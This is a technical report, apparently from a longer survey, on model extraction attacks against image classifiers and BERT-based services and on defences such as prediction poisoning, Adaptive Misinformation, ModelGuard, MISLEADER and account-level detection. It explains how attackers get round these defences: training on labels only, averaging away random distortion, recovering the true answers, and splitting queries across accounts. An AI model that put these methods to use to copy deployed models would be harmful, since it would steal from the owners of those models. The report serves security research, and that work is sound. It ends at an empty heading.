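An experiment on image classifiers illustrates why distance matters. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) copied a CIFAR-10 classifier using blends of CIFAR-10 photographs with images from another collection. The copies became less accurate as the other collection's share rose. Support alone would not distinguish a faint blend from a strong one, because customers would not send a photograph blended with a handwritten digit, even a faint one.

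### Copying from unrelated images

Truong and colleagues also used whole image datasets as queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier that had an accuracy of 95.5%. A copy reached 93.5% with queries from CIFAR-100, which comes from the same source but has different classes. The best copy reached 66.6% with photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and 37.2% with MNIST digits. Guessing would give 10%.

Then they reversed the roles and attacked a classifier of house numbers with random inputs. The copy's accuracy was over 84%. They suggest that reading digits is simple enough for a network to learn even from a classifier's answers to noise. If that is right, the protection a model gets when the attacker's inputs are far from the customers' depends on the task as much as on the distance.

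In data-free extraction, the attacker adapts its queries as the copy trains, rather than drawing them from a fixed, remote distribution. In Truong and colleagues' version, a second network, the generator, turns random numbers into images. It learns to produce images on which the copy and the victim disagree, while the copy learns to match the victim. The attacker can't look inside the victim to see how to change an image, so it sends slightly altered images and compares the answers, which takes many queries. The copy of the house-number classifier took 2 million queries and reached 99% of the original's accuracy, and the CIFAR-10 copy took 20 million and reached 92%.

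Later attacks needed fewer queries and less information. *CaBaGE* (2024) matched earlier results with up to 75.7% fewer queries. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack that uses only the victim's labels, without probabilities, and reaches about 93% of the victim's performance on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), the attacker uses an image generator and text prompts to produce 200,000 images per dataset before querying the victim.

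The important difference for the theory is that $P$ changes during the attack, whereas BODAME is designed for one known $P$. The victims in Truong and colleagues' experiments had no defence and returned their true probabilities. The results therefore show how well copies extrapolate when trained on true answers, but not how well they do when trained on false ones.

### Copying from random words

*Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks on models built on BERT, a public language model that Google had trained on a large amount of text. The first set of attacks used random sequences of words as queries, with a few simple rules, such as making up each question from words in the passage it was supposed to be about. A second set used text from Wikipedia.

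| Task | Original | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Questions about a passage | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |

The last row gives F1 scores, which measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, out of 100. Each of these attacks would have cost less than $400. On a task with only yes-or-no answers, the copy failed to learn from random words.

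On the question-answering task, the copies agreed with the original more closely on real questions than on nonsense. The copy trained on random words scored 78.1 for agreement on real questions and 50.5 on new random-word questions drawn from the same distribution as its training inputs. If agreement simply fell with distance from the training inputs, the second score would be the higher one.

Krishna and colleagues offer evidence for one explanation, that the answer to a nonsense question depends heavily on accidents of training, which a copy can't easily predict. They trained five versions of the original that differed only in their random seeds. Agreement between two versions was typically 90.4 on real questions and 41.2 on random words. All five versions gave the same answer to some nonsense questions, and copies trained on questions with high agreement were clearly better.

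Most of the ability to extrapolate came from the model the attacker started with. The copies were built on BERT, so they already represented ordinary language well. A smaller network trained without that advantage scored 79.5 with the original training questions and 55.9 with random words. The attacker didn't need to start from the same model as the victim, though. A copy built on XLNet, a stronger public model, scored 80.9 with random words, slightly above the BERT copy.

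The victims in these attacks had no defence. In a separate test, Krishna and colleagues attacked a model that had learned to reply that a question has no answer. It gave that reply to 97.2% of the random-word queries. The copy trained on those queries scored 26.6 on real questions that do have an answer, compared with 82.1 for the original. A copy trained with Wikipedia text, which drew the reply less often, scored 67.6. Giving useless answers to random-word queries resembles the defender's strategy in Theorem 2, and it badly damaged the copy, but an attacker can easily spot these answers and throw most of them away.

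### Copying from noise with the same starting weights

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, a case where the queries, and even the outputs being copied, have nothing to do with the customers' task. Researchers in this area call the model being copied the teacher and the copy the student.

The teacher is a small network with one output for each of the ten digits and a few extra outputs that have no meaning. It learns to classify MNIST digits using only the digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did, and it learns to match only the teacher's extra outputs, using only images of random noise. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues' student still classified over half of the test digits correctly after training on three extra outputs. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained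 Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times and got an average accuracy of 55.28%, with single runs between 26% and 76%.

This experiment works only with shared starting weights. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) got 75.16% accuracy with the same starting weights and 9.52%, about chance, with different ones. They also found that noise worked better than real digit images, which they attribute to noise using more of the network's internal features.

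Cloud and colleagues' theorem explains the first step of this process. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0 + \Delta$ the teacher's weights after training. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the copied outputs, on the noise images, with respect to the weights. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One gradient step on the squared error moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The inner product of this step with the teacher's own change is

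$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\Delta)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0 ,$$

so the student never moves against the direction in which the teacher learned. If the teacher's change came from a single small gradient step on its own task, the student's step can't make the student worse at that task, to a first approximation. This holds whatever the queries are.

The theorem applies only if the two models start from the same weights and the teacher stays close to them. The student makes progress only if what the teacher learned changes the copied outputs, so that $J\Delta$ isn't zero. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, stress that the guarantee covers only the student's first step. In their experiments, as the teacher moved further from the starting weights, students improved and then got worse.

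A model with two weights shows how sharing the teacher's starting weights can help a student on inputs it wasn't trained on. Let the model's answer to an input $(x_1,x_2)$ be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and suppose the teacher's weights start at $(0,0)$ and end at $(2,1)$. The student trains only on the teacher's answer to $(1,0)$, which is 2. This sets $w_1$ to 2 and leaves $w_2$ unchanged, so the student matches the teacher on that input whatever weights it started with. Now suppose a customer's input is $(1,1)$, for which the teacher's answer is 3. A student that started at $(0,0)$ ends at $(2,0)$, and its answer improves from 0 to 2. A student that started at $(0,5)$ ends at $(2,5)$, and its answer moves from 5 to 7, further from the teacher's.

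Kitkana and Arora found the same kind of tie in real networks. At each step they removed the part of the student's update that would have helped it classify digits. The student still matched the teacher's outputs on noise just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.14%, which is about chance. So two copies can match the teacher equally well on the attacker's inputs even when only one of them classifies digits much better than chance.

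Sharing starting weights doesn't always help a copy pick up the teacher's behavior outside its training inputs. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher network on both MNIST digits and pictures of clothes, then trained it further so that it confused trousers with sandals. The student started from the teacher's weights before this further training and learned to match only the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. Small convolutional students picked up almost none of the confusion. A very narrow fully connected student picked up about 41% of it, and wider ones picked up less.

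The evidence for language models is less settled. In these experiments, a student model acquires a teacher's preference, such as a favourite animal, by training on lists of numbers that the teacher wrote. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on, and that it usually weakened or vanished when the instructions in the prompt changed. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a related method works when all the weights are trained.

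In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also reproduced the original effect with full training, and found that language models don't strictly need to share starting weights for it to occur. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% of students did, and their median rise was 0.8 points. The trait passed on was also only a preference for an animal, which is far less than a copy of everything a model can do.

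An attacker could meet the condition on starting weights if the company built its product by fine-tuning a public model and the attacker knew which one. Whether a defence would still work then is unknown, because the teachers in all these experiments gave honest answers.

The calculation above suggests that whether the copy improves on customers' inputs depends on the type of defence. If the defender releases a network with altered weights, as in BODAME's second algorithm, the theorem applies to those weights. The student's first step is then partly towards the released model, which serves customers well. If the defender instead changes the outputs after the network has computed them, by an amount $c$, the inner product becomes $\eta(\|J\Delta\|^2 + c^\top J\Delta)$, which can be negative. In the model with two weights, a false answer of −2 to the student's only query would move the student's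 weights from $(0,0)$ to $(-2,0)$. The student would then answer −2 to the customer's question instead of 3, which is worse than its initial answer of 0.

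## Defending image classifiers without knowing the attacker's inputs

In BODAME, the defender knows which inputs the attacker will send. A company that runs an image classifier doesn't, so researchers who design defences for classifiers guess instead. Some guess what the attacker's images look like, and others guess how the attacker's network will respond to training. If the guess is wrong, the attacker can often get round the defence.

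A classifier returns a probability for each class, and researchers usually report how often the most probable class is correct, both for customers and for the copy. They limit how much a defense can distort the probabilities by capping either the accuracy customers lose or the *L1 distance* between the true and altered probabilities, which is the sum of the absolute differences and ranges from 0 to 2.

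### Wrong answers to unfamiliar images

Kariyappa and Qureshi's *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2020) observed that the attacks known at the time all sent images unlike the classifier's training data. Their defence gives wrong answers to such images.

The defender first trains the classifier as usual, but also trains it to give every class the same probability on a set of unrelated images. Its highest class probability, $y_{\max}$, then tends to be high for familiar images and low for others. Next, the defender trains a second network, $\hat f$, to give the correct class as little probability as possible. The service mixes the two networks' answers:

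$$g(x)=(1-\alpha)\,f(x)+\alpha\,\hat f(x),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{1000\,(y_{\max}-\tau)}} .$$

The defender chooses the threshold $\tau$. If it is 0.9, an image with $y_{\max}=0.91$ gets an $\alpha$ of about 0.00005 and the classifier's real answer, while one with $y_{\max}=0.89$ gets an $\alpha$ of 0.99995 and a wrong answer. This is close to the construction in Theorem 2, but it uses the classifier's confidence in place of the customers' support.

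Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the defence on handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and Flowers-17, a set of flower photographs. They report that it lowers the copy's accuracy by up to 40% and customers' accuracy by less than 0.5%. In their most striking result, an attacker who queried the flower classifier with 50,000 ImageNet photographs got a copy that was only 14.3% accurate, but customers' accuracy fell from 98.2% to about 91%. Customers whose images the classifier is least sure about lose out, because their answers come from a network trained to be wrong.

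An attacker could keep only the confident answers, since those are probably honest. Kariyappa and Qureshi reply that this would take many more queries, and that the defender can adjust the two networks so that their confidence levels look alike. Neither point helps against an attacker whose images resemble the customers', because the service answers those images honestly. *Model-Guardian* (2025) takes a similar approach with newer tools, training its detector on images from a known extraction attack and two kinds of image generator.

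### Answers that misdirect the copy's training

Another approach alters the answer to every query, whoever sent it. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, the team behind Knockoff Nets, start from the step that the copy takes when it trains on one answer. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the copy's weights $w$ move in the direction

$$\sum_k \tilde y_k\,\nabla_w \log h(x)_k ,$$

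where $\tilde y_k$ is the probability that the service returned for class $k$. Each class has its own direction, which makes the copy favour that class, and the returned probabilities decide how much each direction counts. The defender looks for altered probabilities that turn the step as far as possible from the one that honest answers would cause.

To do this, the defender finds which answer with all the probability on a single class turns the step furthest, then mixes it with the true answer, up to the permitted L1 distance. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third class turns the step furthest. With a limit of 0.36, the service returns 0.56, 0.16 and 0.28, so the first class still ranks highest. With a limit of 0.9, it returns 0.35, 0.1 and 0.55, so the third class ranks highest and the customer gets the wrong class. A variant forbids changes to the top class.

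The calculation requires the attacker's network, which the defender doesn't have. Orekondy and colleagues used a stand-in and found that a network with random, untrained weights worked best. They tested the defence on six image datasets, with up to 50,000 queries. In the cases they highlight, it reduced accuracy for customers by 1–2%. It reduced the accuracy of copies by 30–53% on MNIST digits and by 13–28% on CUB200, a collection of bird photographs in 200 classes.

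Gradient redirection, the defence in *How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022), gives the defender more control. The defender picks a target direction $z$ and pushes each of the attacker's training steps that way. Each class has a value, the amount by which its own direction points along $z$, and the best answer moves probability from the least valuable classes to the most valuable one. If the values in the example above are −1, 0.5 and 2 and the L1 limit is 0.4, the defender moves 0.2 from the first class to the third, and the service returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Mazeika and colleagues prove that this greedy method finds the best answer, in time proportional to $n\log n$ for $n$ classes.

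They also use the same $z$ for every query, so the pushes from different images share one direction and add up. If each answer opposed its own honest step instead, the pushes could cancel out.

Their stand-in is a network trained for ten passes over the attacker's queries. This makes the distortion transfer better to the real copy, but it requires the defender to have some of the knowledge that BODAME assumed. In the experiments, the attacker sends all its queries before it starts training, and the defender knows which queries they are. A real service would have to pick out the attacker's queries from everyone else's, or train the stand-in on all its traffic.

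### Attackers with images like the customers'

Mazeika and colleagues compared attackers whose queries came from other classes with attackers who picked ImageNet photographs of the customers' classes. The last three columns of the table show how many percentage points each defence added to the copy's error while lowering accuracy for customers by one point.

| Customers' images | Attacker's images | Copy's accuracy, no defence | Adaptive Misinformation | Prediction poisoning | Gradient redirection |
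|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | other classes | 89.8% | 2.5 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | similar classes | 91.0% | 1.4 | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | other classes | 55.5% | 3.1 | 7.7 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | similar classes | 64.5% | 2.7 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| CUB200 | other classes | 58.7% | 23.4 | 14.1 | 16.6 |
| CUB200 | similar classes | 59.7% | 13.5 | 9.3 | 13.8 |

Mazeika and colleagues call the attacks with similar images "far more effective". Without a defence, that is true only for CIFAR-100, where the copy gained nine points, compared with about one point on each of the other two datasets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attackers with similar images also had about three times as many images as the other attackers, which may partly explain the gain.

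The effect on the defences is clearer. In eight of the nine comparisons, the defence did less damage when the attacker had similar images, and in the ninth the difference was 0.1 points. Adaptive Misinformation weakened the most, with the damage it did on the bird photographs falling from 23.4 points to 13.5. This is to be expected, because it relies on a guess about the attacker's images.

In the rows with similar classes, the copies still lost more accuracy than customers did. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which assumes a perfect fit on the customers' inputs. The extra errors must come from imperfect fitting or from remaining differences between ImageNet and CIFAR photographs.

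The defence must also distort the probabilities a lot to have much effect. When Mazeika and colleagues limited the average L1 distance to 0.1, gradient redirection added only 0.5 points to the error of the CIFAR-10 copy trained on similar images. With a limit of 0.5, it added 6.5 points. A customer who uses the probabilities, for instance to decide when a person should check the result, would notice that much distortion.

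### Recovering the true answers

In most of the tests so far, the attacker trains on whatever outputs it receives. Tang and colleagues retested the defences in 2024 against attackers who first try to undo the distortion. They trained classifiers on four datasets, including Caltech-256 (photographs of 256 kinds of object). The attackers queried these classifiers with images from ImageNet or a smaller version of it. Prediction poisoning could change each prediction by an L1 distance of up to 1, but could not change the top class. The table gives the copy's accuracy, and "strongest attack" means the one that produced the most accurate copy.

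| Defence and attack | Caltech-256 | CUB200 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, strongest attack | 83.0% | 71.3% | 66.0% | 87.9% |
| Adaptive Misinformation, answers taken at face value | 76.2% | 52.1% | 63.5% | 82.8% |
| Adaptive Misinformation, strongest attack | 82.8% | 71.6% | 65.6% | 87.1% |
| Prediction poisoning, answers taken at face value | 66.2% | 49.9% | 59.4% | 83.6% |
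| Prediction poisoning, strongest attack | 82.8% | 71.2% | 65.3% | 87.2% |

Both defences protected almost nothing against the strongest attack. But Tang and colleagues gave that attack help that a real attacker wouldn't have. To keep its search for possible true answers manageable, they searched only near the actual one. These rows therefore show the defender's worst case, and real attackers may do less well.

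Another recovery method in the same tests, which didn't have this help, learns to undo the distortion from examples that the attacker makes with its own models. It worked well against prediction poisoning, raising the copy's accuracy from 66.2% to 80.2% on Caltech-256 and from 49.9% to 60.9% on CUB200. Against Adaptive Misinformation, it gained one point on Caltech-256 and made the copies worse on the other three datasets. The difference makes sense because a poisoned answer is a mixture that still contains the true one, which is why Kariyappa and Qureshi designed Adaptive Misinformation to replace the true answer with one from an unrelated network.

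### Grouping answers so that nobody can separate them

Tang and colleagues' own defence, ModelGuard, relies on their lower bound for the attacker's error in recovering the true answers. Let $Y$ be the true answers to $N$ queries, each with $C$ probabilities, let $\hat Y$ be the answers the service returns, and let $\tilde Y$ be the attacker's best reconstruction. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde Y-Y\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{NC}{2\pi e}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2}{NC}\,H(Y\mid\hat Y)\right),$$

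where the entropy $H(Y\mid\hat Y)$ measures how uncertain the true answers remain once the attacker has seen the returned ones. (The probabilities for one image add up to 1, so the bound is only useful if $C$ counts all the classes but one.)

Suppose the attacker learns from the reply only that a single true value lies in an interval of width 0.1, with every value in it equally likely. The entropy is $\ln 0.1$, so by the bound the mean squared error is at least $0.1^2/(2\pi e)\approx 0.0006$. However much computing the attacker does, the best guess is the middle of the interval, which has a mean squared error of $0.1^2/12\approx 0.0008$.

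To keep the entropy high, the stronger version of ModelGuard gives the same reply to many different true answers. For each class, it keeps an ordered list of past answers that ranked that class first. When the model produces a new answer, the service returns the first entry within the L1 limit of that answer. If there isn't one, it adds the new answer to the end of the list and returns it unaltered.

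Suppose there are two classes, the limit is 0.2, and the list contains (0.90, 0.10) followed by (0.75, 0.25). A new answer of (0.81, 0.19) is within the limit of both entries and closer to the second, but the service returns the first. If it returned the closest entry instead, the reply to a repeated query could change as the list grew, and the attacker could use the change to estimate the true answer. In a test of this alternative, 2,335 of 50,000 replies from the Caltech-256 classifier changed when the attacker repeated the query. Averaging the two replies reduced the attacker's error on those answers by about a third.

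With an L1 limit of 1, the best copies of classifiers protected in this way reached 75.2% accuracy on Caltech-256, 55.6% on CUB200, 59.7% on CIFAR-100 and 85.4% on CIFAR-10. Customers still received the correct top class every time. Returning only the top class, without probabilities, would have made the classifiers about equally hard to copy, with the best copies reaching 75.8%, 53.3%, 61.2% and 86.2% in the same order.

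ModelGuard therefore gives customers some information about confidence while protecting the model roughly as well as returning only labels would. It can't do much better while keeping every top class correct, because an attacker can always ignore the probabilities and train on the labels. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, labels alone are enough to train a good copy. Tang and colleagues conclude that no defence which preserves the top class protects such a model effectively. They tested only image classifiers and didn't have the resources to run the ideal recovery attack. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) follows their test protocol to compare older and newer defences on CIFAR-10.

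### Random changes to the input

In the data-free attacks of Truong and colleagues, a generator creates the queries. These attacks led to a different kind of defence. In *Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training* (2023), Wang, Shen and colleagues proposed altering the image before it reaches the classifier. A small network takes the image $x$ and fresh noise $\xi$ and produces a random change $r(x,\xi)$. The service then returns the classifier's output for $x+r(x,\xi)$.

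The random changes interfere with the generator's learning because the attacker has to estimate slopes from the answers to nearly identical images. If the attacker alters an image by 0.01 and the true answer changes by 0.001, the slope is 0.1. If the random changes add another 0.01 to the difference between the two answers, the attacker calculates a slope of 1.1.

The random changes would also harm customers, so the defender trains the classifier and the small network together to tolerate them:

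$$\min_{f,\,r}\ \max_{\mu:\ \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0)\le\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\,\bigl[\ell\bigl(y,\,f(x+r(x,\xi))\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the distribution of the training images with their correct labels $y$, and KL measures how far $\mu$ has moved from it. Another constraint limits the L1 change in the answers. In practice, the defender shifts each batch of training images slightly in directions that increase the loss, then trains on the shifted images.

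The maximum in the objective is over distributions of customers' images, although the method's name suggests protection against the worst possible attacker. Nothing in the objective makes the attacker's copy worse. Training keeps the model's answers steady near the training data, and the defender hopes they remain unsteady on images from an attacker's generator. Wang and colleagues report that the protection weakens as the attacker's queries get closer to the training data.

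They also tested attackers who knew about the defence. One attacker added random changes of its own, which lowered the accuracy of its copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 51.7% to 25.8%. A more natural response is to send each image several times and average the answers. Tang and colleagues point out that an attacker with unlimited queries can turn any random distortion into a fixed one by averaging. This would multiply the millions of queries these attacks already use, but the published tests don't rule it out.

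### Simulated queries and an ensemble

MISLEADER gives up the assumption that the attacker's images look unusual. In this report's notation, its objective is

$$\max_g\ U(f,g;Q)-\lambda\,U(h_g,f;P),\qquad h_g=\arg\min_h\ \mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}\,[\ell(h(X),g(X))],$$

where $U$ measures the agreement between two models on a scale from 0 to 1. This resembles BODAME's problem, with a price $\lambda$ in place of a fixed fidelity budget. However, it judges the copy on the attacker's inputs instead of the customers'.

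The defender doesn't know $P$, so Cheng and colleagues replace it with $\tilde Q$, a distribution of altered training images. They crop, flip, stretch and recolour the images, or turn them grey. The problem they actually solve is

$$\min_g\ \max_h\ \Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,[\ell(f,g)]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde Q}\,[\ell(h,g)]\Bigr\}.$$

The defender trains a simulated copy for a few steps, then adjusts the released model to stay close to the true one while moving away from the simulated copy. The defender repeats this process, does the same for three networks with different architectures, and averages their probabilities.

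The second term now compares the copy with the released model instead of the true one, so it favors released models that are hard to imitate. If the simulated copy could match any released model exactly, this term would be zero whatever the defender released, and the best choice would be to release the true model.

Cheng and colleagues tested MISLEADER on the same data-free attacks as Wang and colleagues. The table gives accuracy, with a ResNet-18 network as the copy.

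| | No defence | Random input changes | MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, customers | 94.9% | 94.2% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, copy trained on probabilities | 87.4% | 51.7% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, copy trained on labels | 84.7% | 76.9% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-100, customers | 76.7% | 75.4% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100, copy trained on probabilities | 58.7% | 29.6% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-100, copy trained on labels | 72.6% | 59.3% | 55.8% |

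MISLEADER improves accuracy for customers because it averages three networks, which is often more accurate than using one. The copy's accuracy falls most when the attack uses the model's probabilities. A different attack, which uses only the top class, did much better against both defences, and on CIFAR-100 it did better even without a defence, with a twentieth of the queries. An attacker choosing between the two would use the top-class attack, and MISLEADER would then lower the copy's accuracy by 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 17 on CIFAR-100.

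The defence also worked when attackers used real images similar to the training data. The copies' accuracy fell from 85.4% to 54.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 53.0% to 28.8% on CIFAR-100. When Cheng and colleagues released a single network instead of three, the best copies had the same architecture as that network. This suggests that an attacker might do better by training an ensemble too, but none of the attackers in these tests did.

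### What the Wasserstein bound promises

Cheng and colleagues support the defence with a theorem about attackers who invent their queries. If the true model and the copy are both $L$-Lipschitz, and the loss changes by at most $\rho$ times the total change in its two arguments, then

$$\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,[\ell(f,h)]-\mathbb{E}_{P}\,[\ell(f,h)]\,\Bigr|\ \le\ 2\rho L\,W_1(Q,P),$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the customers' and the attacker's inputs. For the proof, pair each customer's input with one of the attacker's so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. Between the two inputs of a pair, each model's answer changes by at most $L$ times their distance, so the loss changes by at most $2\rho L$ times that distance. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound.

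The bound limits how much the copy's error can differ between the two sets of inputs. A larger distance between the sets allows the copy to be worse on customers' inputs but doesn't guarantee it, since a perfect copy has no error on either set, however far apart they are. Cheng and colleagues take the bound to mean that a larger distance makes copying harder, which doesn't follow from the inequality.

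In the other direction, the bound guarantees the defender that the copy's error on customers' inputs is at least its error on the attacker's inputs minus $2\rho L W_1$. This guarantee is strongest when the distance is small, but the defence relies on the distance being large. With $\rho=1$, $L=10$ and a distance of only 0.05, the subtracted term is already 1, so if the loss can't exceed 1, the theorem guarantees nothing.

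The premises are also hard to satisfy. MISLEADER trains with a loss based on logarithms of probabilities. This loss becomes arbitrarily steep as a probability approaches zero, so a finite $\rho$ exists only if the probabilities stay above some positive minimum.

### Keeping every label correct

*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) assumes that the attacker has unlabelled images from the same distribution as the classifier's training data. It adapts antidistillation sampling, a defence for language models. A small stand-in network estimates which classes would most harm the copy if it learned to favour them, and the service raises the probabilities of those classes.

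This distortion worked badly when applied directly to classifiers. On CIFAR-100, at a moderate strength, it lowered the copy's accuracy by 5.9 points and the accuracy customers received by 12.2. The company would have done better to release a weaker model. The distortion did not depend on the classifier's confidence, so it changed the top class on images where two classes were nearly tied.

ADS-C fixes this by setting the strength separately for each image. Suppose the top class leads a rival by 3 units on a logarithmic scale, and each unit of strength reduces the lead by 10. The service limits the strength to $(3-0.05)/10=0.295$, which keeps a lead of at least 0.05. It calculates this limit for every rival and uses the lowest. Customers always get the same top class as before. Copies trained on the probabilities lost 29.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.4 on CIFAR-100 and 13.3 on Tiny-ImageNet, which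 has 200 classes.

A lead of 0.05 means that the top class's probability is only about 5% higher than the rival's. Customers who use only the top class are unaffected, but a copy that fits the probabilities slightly wrong can easily rank the rival first. The copy can therefore lose accuracy while customers lose none, even though both see the same kinds of images. The probabilities also become useless as a measure of confidence on images with such a small lead.

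An attacker who trains only on the top-class labels avoids the distortion. In Ullah and Khojasteh's experiments, copies trained on the altered probabilities scored up to 29.7 points lower than copies trained on labels. They present this as a success because the defence removes any reason to copy the probabilities. But the labels remain as useful to the attacker as they were without the defence.

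## Telling an extraction campaign from ordinary use

Theorem 1 assumes that a question gets the same answer whoever asks it. A company that could recognise attackers could answer customers truthfully and send attackers random labels or nothing. The theorem's limit on the copy's error would no longer apply, even if attackers and customers asked exactly the same questions.

A detector has a detection rate, which is the share of the attacker's queries that it flags, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of customers' queries that it flags by mistake. If it sees only the query, it in effect picks a set of inputs to flag. The detection rate is the probability of that set under $P$ and the false-alarm rate is its probability under $Q$, so

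$$\text{detection rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}\ \le\ \sup_{S}\,\bigl(P(S)-Q(S)\bigr).$$

The right-hand side is the *total variation distance* between $P$ and $Q$. It is zero when $P = Q$, so a detector that flags 1% of customers' queries also flags 1% of the attacker's. Customers and the attacker then receive wrong answers equally often, and the detector doesn't help the company.

Watching a whole account gives the company more evidence than a single question does. Suppose 10% of customers' questions and 20% of the attacker's are about mathematics. One maths question is weak evidence of an attack. But if the company flags every account with more than 15 maths questions in its first 100, it catches 87% of attackers' accounts and wrongly flags 4% of customers', assuming the questions are independent. If the attacker instead sends one question from each of 100 accounts, the company loses this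 advantage unless it can tell that the accounts belong together.

### Judging images one at a time

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) presents a detector for attackers who query an image classifier with random public photographs. The detector is a network trained on ImageNet, with its last layer replaced by one that separates the classifier's own training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. In the tests, the attacker sent other ImageNet photographs and customers sent the classifier's test images.

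| Classifier's subject | Attacker's images flagged | Customers' images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Retina scans | 99% | 1% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 4% |
| Birds (CUB200) | 93% | 7% |
| Objects (Caltech-256) | 63% | 44% |

The results were almost the same when the attacker used a different public collection, which the detector had not seen in training. The detector did worst on Caltech-256, where 42% of the class names also appear in ImageNet. Two existing methods for spotting unfamiliar images caught more of the attacker's images there (87% and 88%) at the same 44% false-alarm rate. But when Atli and colleagues required them to accept 95% of customers' images, neither flagged more than 13% of the attacker's.

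If the attacker has plenty of unlabelled images from the same distribution as the training data, Atli and colleagues expect the detector's accuracy to fall to chance, 50%. They argue for this without measuring it, but it follows from the inequality above and applies to any method that flags unfamiliar images. They think such an attacker is realistic because public datasets, search engines and data vendors supply images from almost any domain.

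Even the better results in the table might not be good enough for a real service. If one query in a thousand comes from an attacker, only about one in 76 images the bird detector flags would be an attacker's. If the company gave wrong answers to flagged images, as Adaptive Misinformation does, it would do so for 7% of customers' queries. But the detector judges each image separately, so an attacker can't escape it by opening more accounts.

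### Judging an account by its recent queries

Some customers send photographs that look less like the training data than an attacker's do. Mei and colleagues therefore judge each account by its last 16 or 32 queries. Their defence, D-ADD, stores the mean and spread of the training images' features for each class. Features are the numbers the classifier computes just before choosing a class. D-ADD groups an account's recent images by predicted class and measures how far each group's mean and spread are from the stored values. If a weighted sum of these distances exceeds a threshold, D-ADD gives the account random labels.

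For a single feature, the distance is

$$(\mu_r-\mu_a)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_a)^2,$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation for the training images and $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$ are those for the account's images. Suppose the training images of cats have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. A single image with a value of 4 is unremarkable. But if the images that the classifier labels "cat" for one account have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3, the distance is $1 + 4 = 5$, most of it due to the spread.

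In one test, customers sent CIFAR-10 images and the attacker sent CIFAR-100 images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of customers' queries, D-ADD missed 0.03% of the attacker's queries, while a detector that used the classifier's confidence in single images missed 34%. When customers sent photographs of the same kinds of object from another collection, D-ADD missed 5.7% and the other detector missed 57.8%.

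Recognising attackers let the company stop an attacker who uses only the top-class labels, which the answer-altering defences in the previous section could not do. Without a defence, a label-only attack produced a copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier with 89.0% accuracy. With D-ADD, the copy's accuracy was 10.2%, about the same as guessing, while the model's accuracy for customers stayed at 94.3%.

Mei and colleagues state that all this depends on the assumption that customers' queries, overall, resemble the training data more than attackers' queries do. They argue that an attacker with enough images from the training distribution would not need to copy the model, because it could train its own. But those images might lack labels, which the attacker could buy from the service.

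In one of the D-ADD paper's own tests, the attacker had 5,000 images from the same distribution as CIFAR-10's training data. When the attacker mixed these with other images, D-ADD held the copy's accuracy to 27.5%. The paper counts this as a success because a copy trained on the 5,000 images alone reached 70.5%, so the attacker gained nothing by adding the others. But an attacker who sent only those 5,000 images would look like a customer. For handwritten digits, 600 such images were enough to train a copy with 91.9% accuracy.

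An attacker can also divide its queries among many accounts. Mei and colleagues estimate that this would take thousands of accounts, and they expect the cost to discourage attackers.

### Questions to a language model

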